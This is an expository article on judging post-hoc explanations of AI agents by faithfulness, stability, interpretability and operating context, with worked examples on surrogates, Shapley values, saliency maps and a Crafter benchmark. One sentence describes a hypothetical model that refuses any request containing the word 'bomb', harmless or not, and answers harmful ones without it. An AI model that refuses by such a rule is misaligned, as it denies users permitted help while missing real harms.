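# Criteria for judging post-hoc explanations of AI agents: faithfulness, stability, interpretability and context

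## Trained agents, the methods that explain them, and the four criteria

A post-hoc explanation of an AI agent is an account of the agent's behaviour that a separate method, called an explainer, produces after training. People want these explanations because most agents run on neural networks, which contain too many numbers for anyone to work out from them why the agent took a particular action. An engineer might use an explanation to find a fault, and an operator might use one to decide whether to step in. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 works on measuring explanations, points out that two methods can give conflicting explanations of the same model on the same input. Anyone choosing an explainer therefore needs criteria to judge it by, and four cover most of what matters: whether the explanation matches the agent (faithfulness), whether repeating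 the method gives the same explanation (stability), whether people can use it (interpretability), and whether it takes account of the circumstances in which the agent acted (context).

### The basic terms

An agent is a system that repeatedly observes a situation and chooses an action, and its earlier actions affect later situations. The situation at one step is the state, and the agent receives it as a list of features, such as a vehicle's speed or the distance to the next junction. The policy is the rule that turns a state into an action, or into a probability for each possible action. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states, actions and results in one run.

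Many agents get their policy through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. After each action, the environment returns a number called the reward, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over a run. Other agents are language models that use tools. The model receives a goal in words, then takes steps such as searching the web or changing a booking, and reads what each tool returns before the next step. The log of such a run, with its messages, tool calls and tool outputs, is called the execution record.

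*TREX* (2026), a paper on agents with several objectives, makes the usual distinction between intrinsic and post-hoc explanation. Intrinsic methods restrict the policy from the start to a form that people can read, such as a decision tree. Post-hoc methods leave the opaque policy unchanged and interpret it afterwards. An explanation can also be local, accounting for a single decision, or global, accounting for the agent's overall pattern of behaviour.

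### A warehouse robot

An invented example makes the definitions concrete, and it is small enough to compute with. A warehouse robot observes three yes-or-no facts at every step: whether there is an obstacle ahead, whether its battery is low, and whether it is carrying no parcel. Its policy is this:

1. If there is an obstacle ahead, turn.
2. Otherwise, if the battery is low and there is no parcel on board, go to the charging dock.
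3. Otherwise, drive forward.

The same robot works at two sites. At each site the three facts are independent of one another, and only the battery figure differs.

| Share of steps | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle ahead | 20% | 20% |
| Battery low | 5% | 50% |
| No parcel | 50% | 50% |
| Robot turns | 20% | 20% |
| Robot docks | 2% | 20% |
| Robot drives forward | 78% | 60% |

The docking figure is 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.02 for site A and 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.20 for site B. Nobody has such a rule for a real agent, but this robot's three-line rule is given, so a reader can check any explanation of the robot against it.

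### Why a run is harder to explain than a prediction

Most explainers were developed for single predictions. For example, when a classifier labels a job advertisement as an IT job or not, the explanation lists the words that pushed it towards that label. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with agents, whose success or failure depends on the full trajectory. If the warehouse robot's battery runs out in the middle of an aisle, its last action was to drive forward, and "it was carrying a parcel" explains that action correctly. But an explanation of the last step alone will not show that the run went wrong many steps earlier, when the robot set off on a long delivery with a low battery.

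Chaduvula and colleagues looked for this in the execution records of language-model agents. On a set of airline customer-service tasks, a second language model acting as judge flagged inconsistent tracking of the task's state in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. They describe a slow failure in which each early step looks reasonable, but small errors accumulate until a final tool call can't be fixed. Failures on web-browsing tasks looked faster, with one wrong choice of tool causing the run to fail, but only two of the 33 runs there succeeded, which is a weak basis for comparison.

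*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) distinguishes between explaining an agent's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour, and predictions of those outcomes. Its example is a self-driving car that follows road signs. The sign at the first junction makes the car turn right, so it explains the behaviour. But turning left would lead to the destination by a route of the same length, so the sign has no influence on the distance travelled. The distinction hardly arises for a classifier, because its output does not affect its later inputs.

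Researchers have mostly explained single actions rather than sequences of actions. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) sorted more than 250 papers by what they explain and counted 13 on sequences of actions, compared with 54 that explain a single action by the features of the state in which it was taken.

### What goes in and what comes out

Feature attribution scores how much each feature of a single state contributed to the action the policy chose there. LIME, a widely used method, makes many altered copies of the state, records how the policy responds to each, and fits a simple linear model to the responses, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. SHAP, the other standard method, approximates Shapley values, whose formula is given below. When the state is an image, the scores form a heat map over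 the picture, called a saliency map. Some saliency methods blur one patch of the image at a time and measure how much the policy's output changes. Others trace gradients from the chosen action back to the pixels, which requires access to the inside of the network. For language-model agents, *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) instead defines the task as ranking the earlier components of a run by their contribution to a later behaviour.

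A surrogate is a simpler model, typically a decision tree or a list of rules, that imitates the policy and can be read in its place. It learns from a large set of states, each paired with the action the policy took there, and the result is a complete miniature policy. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in an earlier survey also called *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, describe one such method, VIPER, which samples states according to how much is at stake in them. It measures the stake as the reward the agent expects from following its policy, minus the reward it would expect after the worst available action. For the warehouse robot, a tree with three questions reproduces the policy exactly. Real policies rarely fit into a readable tree. When they don't, Milani and colleagues stress, the reader sees an approximation rather than the policy itself. A surrogate also learns only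 from the states in its sample, so it may imitate the policy poorly in unfamiliar ones.

Counterfactual methods take a state and return the smallest change to it that alters the agent's action. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) finds this change by exact search through neighbouring states, and also returns the connected region of states in which the action stays the same. If the robot is driving forward in a clear aisle with a full battery and no parcel, lowering the battery makes it dock and adding an obstacle makes it turn, so each is a smallest change. Loading a parcel does not change the action. The search is harder with images, and some methods use generative networks to paint the altered state. The results can be odd, as in a counterfactual for the game Ms. Pac-Man, reproduced by Saulières, in which the Ms. Pac-Man character is missing.

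People can also watch the agent, but most of the footage is dull, so summary methods select a few clips from recorded runs. HIGHLIGHTS, the best-known example, rates a state by the difference between the rewards the agent expects from its best and worst actions there. A long empty aisle scores low if a wrong move there barely reduces the expected reward, while a near-collision scores high. The method also favors varied clips, so that the summary doesn't repeat similar situations.

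The newest kind of explanation is a written account by a language model. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes a user's question, such as why an agent in a survival game made a pickaxe instead of a sword, and chooses among SHAP, a counterfactual method, HIGHLIGHTS and a tool that edits the state and reruns the policy. The language model then turns the results into prose. The user doesn't need to know which method suits which question, but the language model can introduce errors by turning noisy evidence into a smooth but mistaken story. Milani and colleagues had already warned about an older version of this problem, in which systems learn from human-written rationales to produce explanations that sound right but aren't grounded in the agent's decision process.

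### Shapley values and background data

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the credit for a joint result among the players. Beechey and colleagues give the example of a parliament of 100 members in which two parties hold 49 seats each and a third holds 2. Any two parties can pass a law together but none can alone, so all three receive a Shapley value of 1/3, whatever their size.

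In an explanation of an agent the players are the features and the result is the probability of the action. Let *F* be the set of all features, *C* a subset of them, and *v*(*C*) the probability that the agent takes the action when it knows only the features in *C*. The score of feature *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr]$$

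The bracketed term is what feature *i* adds when the features in *C* are already known. The fraction weights each term so that the sum equals the feature's average contribution over every order in which the features could be revealed. The scores always add up to the probability with all features known minus the probability with none known.

Now let the robot dock at site A, with no obstacle, a low battery and no parcel. Knowing nothing, one would put the probability of docking at 0.02. The battery fact can arrive at four points:

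- first, when it raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.40;
- after the obstacle fact, from 0.025 to 0.50;
- after the parcel fact, from 0.04 to 0.80;
- last, from 0.05 to 1.

The formula weights these gains by 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, which gives the battery a score of about 0.65. The missing parcel gets 0.24 and the clear path 0.09. The three scores add up to 0.98, the difference between 0.02 and 1.

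The policy always needs a complete state as input, so these calculations require a decision about what "knowing only some features" means. The usual approach is to fill in the missing features with values from a sample of other states, called the background data, and average the policy's output over them. The starting point of 0.02 above therefore depends on site A's states as well as on the robot. With site B's states as background data, the starting point is 0.20, and the same formula divides only 0.80 among the features for the same action by the same policy.

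There are two common ways to fill in the missing feature values. The marginal method draws them from the whole sample, regardless of the known features, which can create states that never occur. The conditional method avoids this by drawing only from states that match the known features, but it can give credit to a feature the policy never uses if that feature varies with one it does use. Beechey and colleagues mainly use the conditional method, drawing from the states the agent visits under its own policy. For the robot, both methods give the same result because its three facts are independent.

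Their car example shows how much the scores depend on the assumption. The sign at the junction gives a direction, right, and a distance, 10 miles, and the car turns right. One possible car follows the direction and picks at random when the direction is hidden. Another turns right if it can see either piece of information. The two behave identically when the whole sign is visible, but the direction scores 0.5 and the distance 0 for the first car, while each scores 0.25 for the second.

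### The four criteria

Suppose an explainer returns the sentence "the robot docked because its battery was low". Each criterion puts a different question to it.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents the behaviour of the agent it explains. The low-battery explanation is accurate for the docking state, because a full battery would have sent the robot forward. But someone who takes it to mean that a low battery always leads to docking will be wrong whenever the robot is carrying a parcel.

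Stability is how little an explanation changes when someone slightly alters the inputs, redraws the data or reruns the explainer. A fresh sample from site A might not rank the battery first, because a hundred steps there contain two dockings on average and may well contain none.

Interpretability is how well people can read an explanation and use it, for instance to predict what the agent will do. One way to test it is to ask a floor supervisor who has read the sentence explaining the robot's behavior whether they expect the robot to dock when it has a low battery and a parcel.

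An explanation meets the context criterion if it takes account of the agent's operating context, meaning the states the agent encounters, the actions and tools available to it, its history and its goal. At site A, the robot's battery is rarely low, so it makes sense for an explanation to single that out. At site B, the battery is low half the time, as often as the robot is without a parcel, so an explanation that names only the battery leaves out the lack of a parcel, which matters just as much.

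### One property, several names

The literature does not use these words consistently. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, complain that different works call the same property robustness, stability or even fidelity.

"Fidelity" has at least two meanings. In *ReShap* (2026), it is how often a surrogate picks the same action as the policy. Subhash and colleagues use it as a synonym for faithfulness, meaning how well the explanation captures the model's true decision process. The second meaning is much stricter, because two models can act alike for different reasons.

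"Robustness" is used even less consistently. Subhash and colleagues use it for how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Elashkin and Grumberg's "robustness region" describes the agent's action, not the explanation. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) calls an explanation robust only if different methods with the same goal agree on it. Pinto and Paquette (2024), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, use "stability" to mean similar explanations for similar inputs, whereas *φ-Table* (2025) uses it to mean reproducibility when the data is resampled. Dembinsky and colleagues avoid both words, using "continuity" for similar inputs and "consistency" for repeated runs on the same input.

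From here on, faithfulness has the meaning given above and also stands in for "fidelity". The agreement score, which is the share of states in which a surrogate picks the policy's action, is one way to measure it. Stability covers altered inputs, redrawn data and reruns, with the kind of change named where it matters. It does not cover agreement between different explainers. Interpretability is close to what Pinto and Paquette call intelligibility. It differs from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation sounds, whether or not it is faithful. Pinto and Paquette use "context" for the intended user and that user's purpose. Here, "operating context" always means the agent's circumstances, and the reader's purpose is referred to by that name.

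## Faithfulness: does the explanation match what the agent does?

An explanation of an agent can be judged on its faithfulness to the agent's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour, or predictions of those outcomes. Beechey and colleagues draw this distinction and compute Shapley values for each. The same feature can get very different scores depending on which of the three is being explained.

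In their self-driving car example, every action loses 1 point and reaching the destination earns 10. The car turns right at the first junction and left at the second, for a total of 8. Suppose the car follows the direction on each sign, or turns at random when the direction is hidden. At the first junction, the direction scores 0.5 for behaviour but 0 for reward, since a left turn there would also lead to a total of 8. At the second junction, hiding the direction lowers the expected reward from 9 to 4 because the car might turn the wrong way, so the direction scores 5 for reward. The distance on the sign never affects this car's turns, but an observer who reads "10 miles" should expect less reward than one who reads "2 miles". For prediction, the distance therefore scores −0.25 at the first junction and +0.25 at the second.

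In the code-breaking game Mastermind, the board starts empty and the agent always opens with the guess AA. The empty bottom row gets the most credit for that guess because it marks the start of the game. It gets no credit for the reward, since every opening guess does equally well. Its score for prediction is negative because the empty board has the lowest expected reward of any state. Someone who saw only the negative score might wrongly conclude that the empty row makes the agent play worse.

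It is also unclear whether an explanation must match the model's decision process or only its behaviour. Subhash and colleagues ask for a match with the decision process. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) requires only accuracy about the model's behaviour on a particular input. Most practical tests also assess only behaviour, by comparing inputs with outputs.

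### The agreement score

Surrogates are the easiest explanations to check, because a surrogate picks a definite action in every state. Let π be the agent's policy, π̂ the surrogate and *D* a set of test states. The agreement score is

$$\text{agreement}(\hat\pi,\pi) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \mathbf{1}\,[\hat\pi(x) = \pi(x)]$$

where the bold 1 stands for 1 if the two actions are the same and 0 if they differ. The test states should be ones the surrogate did not learn from. For example, *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) fits trees to 100,000 pairs of states and actions and computes the score on another 20,000.

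As a surrogate for the warehouse robot, the rule "turn if there is an obstacle, otherwise drive forward" correctly predicts the robot's action in every state except the docking states, where it is always wrong. Docking states make up only 2% of steps at site A, so the rule scores 98%. A reader who trusted the rule because of that score would wrongly believe that the robot never recharges.

The score is an average over steps, so rare actions barely affect it. Even the rule "always drive forward" scores 78% at site A. *ReShap* contains an extreme case, a Ms. Pac-Man agent that takes the same action at every step of its recorded runs. A surrogate that always predicted that action would score 100%. Two easy precautions are to report what a constant guess would score and to report agreement separately for each action. For the robot, agreement is 100% each for turning and driving forward, and 0%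 for docking.

### Weighting states by what is at stake

Not every rare mistake matters. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, the paper that introduced VIPER, weight each state by

$$w(x) = V(x) - \min_a Q(x,a)$$

VIPER samples its training states according to this stake. *V*(*x*) is the total reward the agent expects from following its policy in state *x*, and *Q*(*x*, *a*) is the total it expects from taking action *a* first and following the policy afterwards. The same weights work just as well for scoring a surrogate. Suppose the worst possible action reduces the robot's expected reward by 50 points in a docking state, because its battery may run out in an aisle, and by 1 point in any other state. The docking states then have a total weight of 0.02 × 50 = 1.00, and all other states together have a weight of 0.98. The surrogate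 that never docks now agrees with the policy on 0.98 of the total weight of 1.98, or just under half.

Bastani and colleagues also constructed a case in which choosing a surrogate by plain agreement with the policy gives the wrong one. A surrogate that always goes left disagrees with the policy in a share of steps that shrinks towards zero as runs get longer, but it earns no reward. One that always goes right disagrees in a share that doesn't shrink, yet earns within a fraction of a point of the maximum reward.

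The weights can hide some errors, though. At the car's first junction, both turns lead to a total of 8, so the weight there is zero. A surrogate that turned left would not be penalised, although it would be plainly wrong about what the car does. Weighting by stakes shifts the test away from the agent's behaviour and towards the outcomes of that behaviour. This is useful for checking whether the surrogate has captured what the agent needs to succeed, but much less useful for finding odd habits, since some of them don't affect the outcome.

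### Running the surrogate in the agent's place

A more direct check is to let the surrogate control the system and compare its total reward, or return, with the agent's. This can reveal faults that a comparison on recorded states can miss. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a neural policy balances a pole on a moving cart by applying smooth, finely graded forces. A decision tree fitted to the policy has only a limited set of force levels. Its forces closely match the policy's on recorded states, but when the tree controls the cart, it switches rapidly between pushing one way and the other.

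A surrogate's errors can also build up. One wrong action may lead it to a state that the agent never visited, where it is more likely to go wrong again. For example, the battery is low in 5% of the recorded steps at site A, but if the surrogate that never docks controlled the robot, the battery would soon be low all the time.

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses an existing algorithm, DAgger, to counter the problem. DAgger collects states from runs by the agent and from runs by the tree, labels each with the action the agent would take there, refits the tree and repeats. This teaches the tree what the agent would do after the tree's own mistakes. But DAgger's known guarantee is weak when a single wrong action can forfeit all later reward. Bastani and colleagues show that the bound on lost reward can then grow with the square of the run's length. With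 their weights, it grows only in proportion to the length, provided the tree is accurate in those critical states.

They also prove an exact link between single mistakes and the final return. At each state the surrogate visits, take

$$V(x) - Q(x,\hat\pi(x))$$

which is the reward lost by following the surrogate for one step and the original policy from then on. The expected sum of these losses over a run equals the whole difference between the agent's return and the surrogate's. So a comparison of returns already weights every mistake by its cost, and it needs no estimate of *Q*.

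Equal returns do not establish that the surrogate is faithful. The car that turns left at the first junction earns the same total as the car that turns right. Perfect returns in tests also do not rule out rare failures. VIPER's trees, each with fewer than 1,000 nodes, earned perfect reward in three control tasks, including a toy version of the game Pong, but a formal check of the Pong tree found a case in which it loses. A good evaluation gives both agreement and return, as *ReShap* does, because they measure different things.

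The choice of training states affects both figures. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) fits surrogates for Ms. Pac-Man agents to 36 points, one on the boundary between each pair of the nine actions. The later *ReShap*, by the same two researchers and a co-author, instead uses every state from 1,000 recorded episodes, so that the surrogate reflects where the agent spends its time.

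### Testing attributions by changing the state

An attribution scores features but doesn't pick an action, so testers can't count how often it agrees with the agent. Instead, they change the state and watch how the policy responds. Written explanations usually need different tests, because someone first has to work out what a sentence predicts.

Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the policy gives, in state *x*, to the action under explanation. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, defined infidelity as

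$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top} I - [\,p(x) - p(x - I)\,]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

*I* is a change to the state, drawn at random from a set that the tester chooses, and φ is the list of attribution scores. The product φᵀ*I* is the sum of each feature's change times its score, which gives the predicted drop in probability. The term in square brackets is the actual drop. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two, so lower is better.

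The docking robot shows how much an explanation's infidelity can depend on which changes the tester makes. Each fact has the value 1 as it stands (clear path, low battery, no parcel) and 0 when flipped. Flipping any one fact stops the robot from docking, so the probability of docking falls by 1. If the tester flips one fact at a time, the scores 1, 1 and 1 predict every drop exactly and have an infidelity of 0. The Shapley scores for site A, 0.65 for the battery, 0.24 for the missing parcel and 0.09 for the clear path, have an infidelity of about 0.51. If the tester instead flips all three facts together, the probability still falls by 1, but the scores 1, 1 and 1 predict a fall of 3 and have an infidelity of 4. The Shapley scores add up to 0.98 and have an infidelity of 0.0004, so the ranking reverses even though the robot and the two explanations are the same.

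Yeh and colleagues proved a general version of this. Tiny changes to one feature at a time make the gradient the best possible explanation. Setting one feature at a time to zero favours occlusion, while removing groups of features with a particular set of probabilities favours Shapley values. The choice of changes therefore partly determines which attribution method scores best on infidelity.

Other tests need only the set *R* of features that the explanation picks out. Write *x*<sup>R</sup> for the state with only those features kept and *x*<sup>∖R</sup> for the state with those features removed:

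$$\text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(x^{R})$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x^{\setminus R})$$

A low sufficiency score is good because it means the chosen features are enough to keep the action likely, while a high comprehensiveness score is good because the action becomes unlikely without them. Both measures come from work on text, where removing a feature means deleting a word. For an agent, the tester has to decide what to replace a removed feature with.

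The prediction gaps PGI and PGU add random noise to features instead of deleting them. Let *S*<sub>k</sub> be the *k* features with the highest scores:

$$\text{PGI}_k = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|p(x) - p(x')\bigr| \quad \text{with noise only in the features in } S_k$$

$$\text{PGU}_k = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|p(x) - p(x')\bigr| \quad \text{with noise only in all the other features}$$

The altered state is *x*′. PGI (the gap on important features) should be large, and PGU (the gap on unimportant ones) should be small. Evaluators usually compute both for several values of *k* and take the area under each curve. Because both measures use the absolute value, a rise in the action's probability counts as much as a fall, unlike in comprehensiveness.

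### Two sensors and one stopped machine

Suppose a machine has two smoke sensors, either of which can stop it alone, and both have just fired. An explainer names the first sensor. If the tester removes only the second sensor's signal, the machine still stops, so sufficiency is 0, the best possible score. If the tester removes only the first sensor's signal, the machine also still stops, so comprehensiveness is 0, the worst possible score here. With noise that switches signals off, PGU is likewise perfect and PGI is as bad as it can be. If infidelity is measured by changing one signal at a time, the best explanation gives both sensors a score of zero, because removing either one alone makes no difference.

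The test results are reversed for the robot's docking decision. Suppose that removing the robot's inputs means replacing them with a full battery, a parcel on board and a clear path. The explanation "because its battery was low" then gets a perfect comprehensiveness score of 1, since the robot would not have docked with a full battery. But if the tester keeps only the low battery, the robot has a parcel on board and drives on, so sufficiency is also 1, the worst score. The results differ because the robot docks only when several conditions hold together, whereas the machine stops when any one of its conditions holds. In both cases, an explanation that names a single condition passes one test and fails the other.

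Naming more features fixes the problem in both examples. An explanation that names both sensors scores 0 for sufficiency and 1 for comprehensiveness, and so does one that names the low battery and the missing parcel. But in these examples an explanation that named every feature would score just as well, so a comparison between explainers is fair only if they name the same number of features.

### Choosing a test by its use

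Shanklin and colleagues prove that such disagreements don't depend on a strange model. Their model has four yes-or-no features and a score from 0 to 20 that never falls when a feature is switched on. They compare three attributions of the same output, and for the last two tests they use only the two highest-scoring features from each.

| Attribution scores | Features selected | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
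|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution wins one test.

They write eight published measures in a common form. In each, a tester chooses which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results into one number. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness differ in the inputs they compare and in whether the score should hold steady or fall. The measures usually average the results, though one of the eight uses a correlation. An average can hide one altered state in which the explanation fails badly, much as the 98% figure hid the docking decisions.

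Shanklin and colleagues think this disagreement arises mainly because explanations are ambiguous, rather than because people hold rival ideas of faithfulness or measure it with different amounts of error. On their account, everyone agrees that an explanation should be accurate about the model, but a bare list of features leaves open which fact about the model it states. "The first sensor" could mean that this sensor was enough to stop the machine, or that the machine would have kept running without it. Sufficiency is the right test for an inspector who wants to know whether the machine had a good reason to stop, since one working sensor is reason enough. A technician who wants to restart the machine has to deal with both sensors, so the right test is comprehensiveness.

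Shanklin and colleagues' case study is about loans rather than AI agents. US lenders who refuse credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values to choose those reasons, comparing the applicant with a reference applicant whom the bank would approve. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference applicant should be close to the approval threshold, because the reasons are meant to show applicants where they fell short.

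Interacting factors are harder to handle. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points of risk, but only when they occur together, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 points into 2 and 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the missed payments and the inquiries. But correcting the credit-use figure alone would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If that figure were a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone also fails in some cases. If either of two factors is enough for a penalty and both are present, correcting one changes nothing, so neither is listed, as in the sensor problem.

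So the analysis makes the choices visible and rules some of them out, but sometimes more than one remains. It also covers only attributions and selected features for one output of a fixed model, tested by changing the input. It doesn't cover surrogates or tests that retrain the model. It can't assess a run of many steps either, because each comparison uses only the model's scores on an original input and an altered one.

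Other researchers are harsher. Shanklin and colleagues quote Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, who studied fidelity metrics and judged some of them "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". They also cite Azzolin and colleagues, who doubt that faithfulness is always a sensible design goal for networks that process graphs. The two positions are partly compatible. When a test doesn't suit its use, researchers need to choose a better one, but some tests go wrong even when everyone agrees on what they should measure.

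### States the agent could never meet

The clearest failures of that sort come from altered inputs that the agent would never meet. On the self-driving car's route, one sign reads "right, 10 miles" and the other "left, 2 miles". If a tester replaces the distance on the first sign with the one from the second, the car sees "right, 2 miles", and its experience of the route doesn't settle what it should do. If it then behaves differently, the cause could be that the distance matters or just that the sign is unfamiliar.

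Blacking out part of a picture can change a classifier's output even if that part is unimportant, because the classifier has never seen black patches. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) found that this effect can invalidate a test. In some of its experiments, a standard removal score rated completely random explainers above explainers whose output matched the known correct answer, which is wrong whatever the purpose.

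An earlier remedy, ROAR, retrains the model on inputs with the supposedly important features removed. The model has then been trained on inputs with gaps, but the shape of the gaps can reveal the correct answer. If an explainer always cuts out the outline of a bird, the retrained model can learn to identify birds from the shape of the hole. ROAR also requires retraining the model for every explainer tested.

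F-Fidelity instead fine-tunes the model once, on inputs with randomly chosen parts missing. Because these parts are chosen independently of any explainer, they can't reveal which features it marked as important. The test then never removes more of the input than was removed during fine-tuning. If the ordinary test would remove a share α of the *s* features an explanation marks, F-Fidelity removes at most the smaller of α*s* and β*n*, where *n* is the total number of features and β is the largest share removed during fine-tuning. To check the method, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to a good explainer, so they knew the correct ranking of the resulting versions in advance. F-Fidelity recovered this ranking better than earlier measures on images, text and time series.

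They did not try it on agents. One could fine-tune a copy of a policy in the same way, using the original policy's actions as the correct answers. But the test would apply to the copy, and someone would have to check that the copy still acts like the original.

The conditional method, which Beechey and colleagues prefer, avoids impossible states. On the car's route, "right" always comes with "10 miles", so the car never sees a false sign. But the direction or the distance alone identifies the junction, so each scores 0.25, even if the car never reads the distance. These scores are acceptable for finding which information would let an observer reproduce the car's behaviour, but misleading for an engineer who wants to know which part of the sign the car relies on.

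### Saliency maps put to the test

A simulator can avoid this dilemma. The tester changes the situation itself and the simulator draws a proper picture of it, so the tester doesn't have to edit what the agent sees. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) used this method on agents that play Atari games. At the time, researchers often used saliency maps to support their explanations of such agents.

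They first looked at how researchers used the maps. Among 90 papers, they found 11 that drew conclusions about an agent's behaviour from saliency maps, making 46 claims in total. Forty of the claims tried to explain what the agent had learned, and only three came with any further experiment. Some were hard to disprove, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, because nobody had said what evidence would count against it.

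Atrey and colleagues proposed writing each claim in a fixed form: these objects are salient, so the agent has learned this concept, which results in this behaviour. A claim in this form implies what should happen when the objects move. To test such claims, they trained agents on Breakout and Amidar in a version of the Atari environment that let them set the position of every object. They then made three types of saliency map for the altered games.

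The most famous claim was that agents playing Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, had learned to aim at tunnels. Agents often open a tunnel through the wall and send the ball behind it, and saliency maps light up around the tunnel. If the claim were right, the bright area should follow the tunnel when the wall moves sideways. Instead, the highlighting depended heavily on the tunnel's position on the screen. The tunnel became less salient when the bricks moved left and more salient when they moved right, and the pattern still didn't carry over when the ball and paddle moved left as well.

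In Amidar, where the player fills in a grid of passages while avoiding enemies, the saliency maps often marked the displayed score as strongly as the player's figure. This could mean that the agent used the score to guide its route. To test this, Atrey and colleagues froze the score, counted it down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. All four changes altered the agent's reward, usually because it died early, which supported part of this interpretation by showing that the agent responded to the displayed score. But the score's saliency hardly changed, whether the agent played almost normally or much worse. The correlation between changes in saliency and reward ranged from 0.04 to 0.27 and was statistically significant for only one of the four changes to the score.

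The last claim was that Amidar agents pay attention to nearby enemies, because closer enemies seemed to have higher saliency. In 1,000 recorded frames, an enemy's distance was at best weakly related to its saliency, and the direction of the relation was not the same for every enemy. Moving enemies nearer or further away had almost no effect on their saliency.

Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but can't establish them. That seems right, though the experiments test the maps' faithfulness less directly than they appear to. In Breakout, the map could be accurate about a network that responds to one region of the screen and has no concept of a tunnel. The experiment refuted people's interpretation of the map. The Amidar score is stronger evidence against the maps themselves, since the agent's play changed a great deal and the maps did not.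 Both results come from one type of agent in two games.

*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) presents what it describes as the first computational comparison of the maps' fidelity for such agents. It first tunes each method's settings, such as how much of the picture to alter at a time, because a poor setting can make a good method look bad. It also applies sanity checks, which scramble the network's learned weights and make the map again. If the map looks the same afterwards, it can't be showing what the network learned. Passing this check is only a minimum requirement, because a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong things.

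## Checking explanations written in words

Checking a sentence such as "the robot docked because its battery was low" requires working out what it implies about the robot and comparing that with a trusted reference. Atrey and colleagues did this by hand for claims based on saliency maps. Language models now write explanations in bulk, so researchers usually have a second language model pull out the claims. The reference can be the agent itself, an exact calculation about its environment, or the log of its run.

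### Predicting the agent from the explanation

In a simulation test, a person or a language model reads the explanation and predicts what the agent will do in new states. The score is the share of predictions that match the agent's actions.

The test scores explanations on how accurately they describe the agent, even when the agent behaves badly. *Self-CTRL* (2026), a paper on training language models to explain themselves, gives the example of a model that refuses a request if and only if it contains the word "bomb". The rule is poor, but if the model follows it and explains it, an auditor can predict which harmless requests the model will refuse and which harmful ones it will answer.

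An explanation's score can depend heavily on which states are used to test it. In the warehouse robot example, suppose a tester starts from the docking state, with a clear path, a low battery and no parcel, and changes one fact at a time. A reader who has only the low-battery sentence expects the robot to dock whenever its battery is low. This reader predicts correctly when the battery is full, but incorrectly when the robot has a parcel on board or faces an obstacle, so the sentence scores 1 out of 3. If the tester changed only the battery, because it is the only fact the sentence includes, the sentence would get a perfect score.

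### Three policies in one game

Kim and colleagues ran a simulation test on agents in Crafter, a Minecraft-like game in which the player gathers resources, makes tools and meets monsters. They trained three policies with different rewards. Diamond Seeker earns extra reward for achievements connected with diamonds, Item Hoarder earns extra reward for a larger inventory, and Pacifist loses reward for attacking monsters. Anyone who knows this kind of game can think of a plausible reason for most actions, but that reason will be the same for all three policies, so to do well an explainer has to find out what is distinctive about the one it is explaining.

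Their benchmark, CRAFTER-XAI-Bench, has 41 scenarios. Each combines a policy, a state and a question, such as why the agent doesn't run away from monsters or when it will sleep. The scoring goes like this:

1. The explainer answers the question in prose.
2. A language model acting as evaluator reads the answer and writes five predictions. Each consists of a claim from the answer, a change to the state that would test the claim, and the action to expect if the claim is true.
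3. A program makes each change and runs the policy on the edited state.
4. The score is the share of the five predictions that match the policy's actions.

The evaluator invents the tests, but the policy's own actions decide which predictions are right. The evaluator also rated how fluent each answer was.

| Explainer | Faithfulness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the explanation tools, with no language model | 0.20 | 0.26 |
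| Plain language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Language model with tools, unchecked draft | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| The same, after reflecting on its draft | 0.18 | 0.96 |
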